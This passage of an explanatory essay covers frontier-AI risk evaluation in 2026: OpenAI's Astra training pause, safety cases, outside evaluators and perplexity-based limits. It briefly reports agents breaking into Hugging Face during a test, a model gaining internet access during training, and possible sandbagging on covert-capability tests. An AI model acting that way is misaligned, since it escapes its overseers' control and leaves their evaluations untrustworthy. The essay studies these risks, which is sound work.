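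Developers also rely on older models informally when judging new ones. One outside analyst agreed that Claude Opus 4.5 was below Anthropic's danger thresholds, but would have been much less sure from the published tests alone. The analyst also relied on METR's time horizons and on the assumptions that the model was continuous with earlier ones and hadn't involved a big increase in scale. Assuming continuity is reasonable when progress is steady, but tests after a training run are largely meant to check whether that assumption holds.

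### OpenAI's training hold in August 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can, without human help, find and exploit severe, unknown flaws in real software or carry out complex attacks on highly secure targets. OpenAI based the announcement on several days of preliminary tests and the assessments of outside experts, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026). The company paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements, and said that Astra had not taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

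Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave both Astra's results and the Hugging Face incident as reasons for slowing down. The company had paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It was also holding back its largest planned RL run while it carried out smaller-scale training and evaluations to see how the models behaved, whether the safeguards worked and whether there was more evidence of alignment, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outpaced safety and alignment.

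OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, a level none of its earlier models had reached. It described both steps in its post *Path to Astra*.

OpenAI had Astra's worrying results three weeks before the restart, so the large run can't have brought the model close to the threshold. The classification describes what Astra could do after all its training up to that point, but it doesn't show which stage of training produced those capabilities. Finding out would require testing earlier checkpoints under the same conditions.

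OpenAI also tightened its controls before it was sure. It took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to a firm classification, and if OpenAI had waited for the firm classification, it would have spent those days working with a Critical model under the old controls.

The smaller runs are harder to assess. Suppose that runs with 1% and 10% of the planned compute raise a hacking score from 20% to 25% and 30% respectively. If each tenfold increase in compute adds about five points, the full run should reach about 35%. That forecast is useful if the trend holds, but one based on a small run that ended during a long plateau, like the one in the *RL Grokking Recipe* experiment, would be badly misleading. OpenAI's stated aims for the smaller runs were also more about behaviour and safeguards than capability, and a short run may end before a model learns bad habits that a longer one would reinforce.

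The same month, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, because its models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds. It also planned stronger safeguards for scaling up post-training, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Accounts differed on who would do the testing. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its central Preparedness team, but a spokesperson denied this and said that research leaders for each risk area reported to the head of safety, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026).

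### Safety cases and reviews at each stage

By November, OpenAI had also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For a training run, developers have to make most of the argument before the new checkpoint exists. They can draw on smaller runs, earlier checkpoints and the strength of their safeguards, but they also need to forecast the run's effect and check that forecast against intermediate checkpoints during the run.

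OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research, when the company trains and tests a model in isolation; internal deployment, when employees use it for practical work; and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move to the next stage. Reviewers ask whether the protections together are sufficient for the model's capabilities and the access it is about to get. The Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

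The early rules depended on how much training a model had received since its last test, whereas these reviews depend on what it will be allowed to do next. That is an improvement in one respect, because greater access can make a model more dangerous. But a model might go through many RL runs within the research stage without reaching a new review, unless OpenAI also sets checks between runs. Models can also cause harm during the research stage. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test, and in September OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access during training. That halt lasted 11 days, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

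OpenAI has begun to let outsiders see some of this evidence. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on what each assessment needs, these groups can get access to checkpoints, training data and the researchers responsible. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, with access to selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints. One of the claims they will examine is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.

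This is closer to a before-and-after comparison than anything in the companies' formal rules. But it concerns what training encouraged a model to do, and the first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

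### Criticism of the companies' evidence

Alexa Pan, in a July 2026 post for Redwood Research, argued that companies present their alignment assessments as more reliable than they are. Part of her argument is that tests of covert capabilities, which measure how well a model can do something harmful without anyone noticing, are weak. Companies cite low scores as evidence that a model couldn't do much harm undetected, but Pan thinks models probably recognise the tests, could plausibly be sandbagging, and may not have had enough elicitation.

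Tests can underestimate a model's capabilities even when the model tries its best. Suppose evaluators prompt a new checkpoint to slip a hidden flaw past a code reviewer, without training it on the task, and it succeeds in 5% of attempts. They can't tell from this result whether a week of fine-tuning would raise the success rate to 8% or 60%. To find out, they have to fine-tune the model on tasks similar enough to the dangerous one to bring out the skill. General training to follow instructions is a poor substitute because it rarely includes practice at deceiving a reviewer.

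The model may never get such training in real use, so the 5% may still be a fair estimate of what it could do on its own behalf today. But the developer then has to show that the model couldn't close the gap by itself, which a low score alone doesn't show.

A researcher who helped start the work on dangerous-capability tests in 2022 recalled warning colleagues that the tests would be "worse than useless" unless fine-tuning became an important part of them. Everyone agreed it would, but almost three years later fine-tuning still wasn't standard practice.

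OpenAI partly agrees with Pan, since it treats the result of one-time elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capabilities. METR's first Frontier Risk Report also relies on claims that such assessments are reliable. According to Pan, METR broadly shares the companies' view of these assessments but is less certain. The disagreement is therefore largely about how far to rely on the results. Pan's criticism is strongest when a company uses a low score to justify weaker safeguards, and matters less when the company has other reasons to keep strict ones.

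### Limits based on how well a model predicts text

A measure that needed no elicitation would avoid some of these problems. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Developers take text that the model has not trained on and record the probability, p, that the model gives to each token that actually comes next. For N tokens,

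log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and perplexity is e raised to that power. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely tokens every time. Lower numbers mean better predictions.

The table shows the scores Pachocki gave for OpenAI's models on the company's internal code. The middle column gives the geometric mean of the probabilities, assuming he used natural logarithms.

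| Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 and fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 and productive step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.80 | over 45% | transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 47% | groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | further abilities that he can't yet identify |

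Pachocki argues that pre-training creates a model's latent capabilities, which prompting, fine-tuning and RL then bring out. Benchmarks go out of date as models improve, but perplexity has remained informative since GPT-2. He wants companies to agree not to cross a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can better understand and monitor their models.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and proposed using it alongside other evaluations. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki did not specify a first limit or a date.

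Pachocki concedes that the proposal has a serious weakness for judging an RL run, because step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. OpenAI's figures describe the base model, before RL, so a company could run RL on the same base model for a year and keep reporting the same number. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. He infers that nearly all of the company's progress between them came from post-training and the move to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have allowed most of that progress.

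A limit on perplexity could still be useful because it would restrict what later training has to work with. If RL mostly brings out latent capabilities, a weaker base model gives it less to bring out. But the limit would have to be strict enough to allow for everything future post-training might achieve, and the long gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 suggests that could be a lot. If RL on long tasks also creates new skills by combining old ones, the limit would have to be even stricter.

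Comparing companies would also be difficult, because perplexity depends on the text and on how a company divides it into tokens. Suppose a model has a log-perplexity of 0.90 per token on a document of 1,000 tokens, for a total of 900. If a new system splits the same document into 900 tokens and the total stays the same, the score becomes 1.00. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this effect, but not the effect of different test documents or training data. OpenAI's test text is its own private code, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has also suggested that the shape of OpenAI's graph may be partly an artefact of how it measured the scores.

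Even if scores were perfectly comparable, developers couldn't tell from a model's score which abilities it had. Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to the graph by saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point. Pachocki largely agrees, writing that it wasn't clear beforehand what would emerge at each level and that companies may not yet be testing for whatever capabilities emerge between 0.68 and 0.70.
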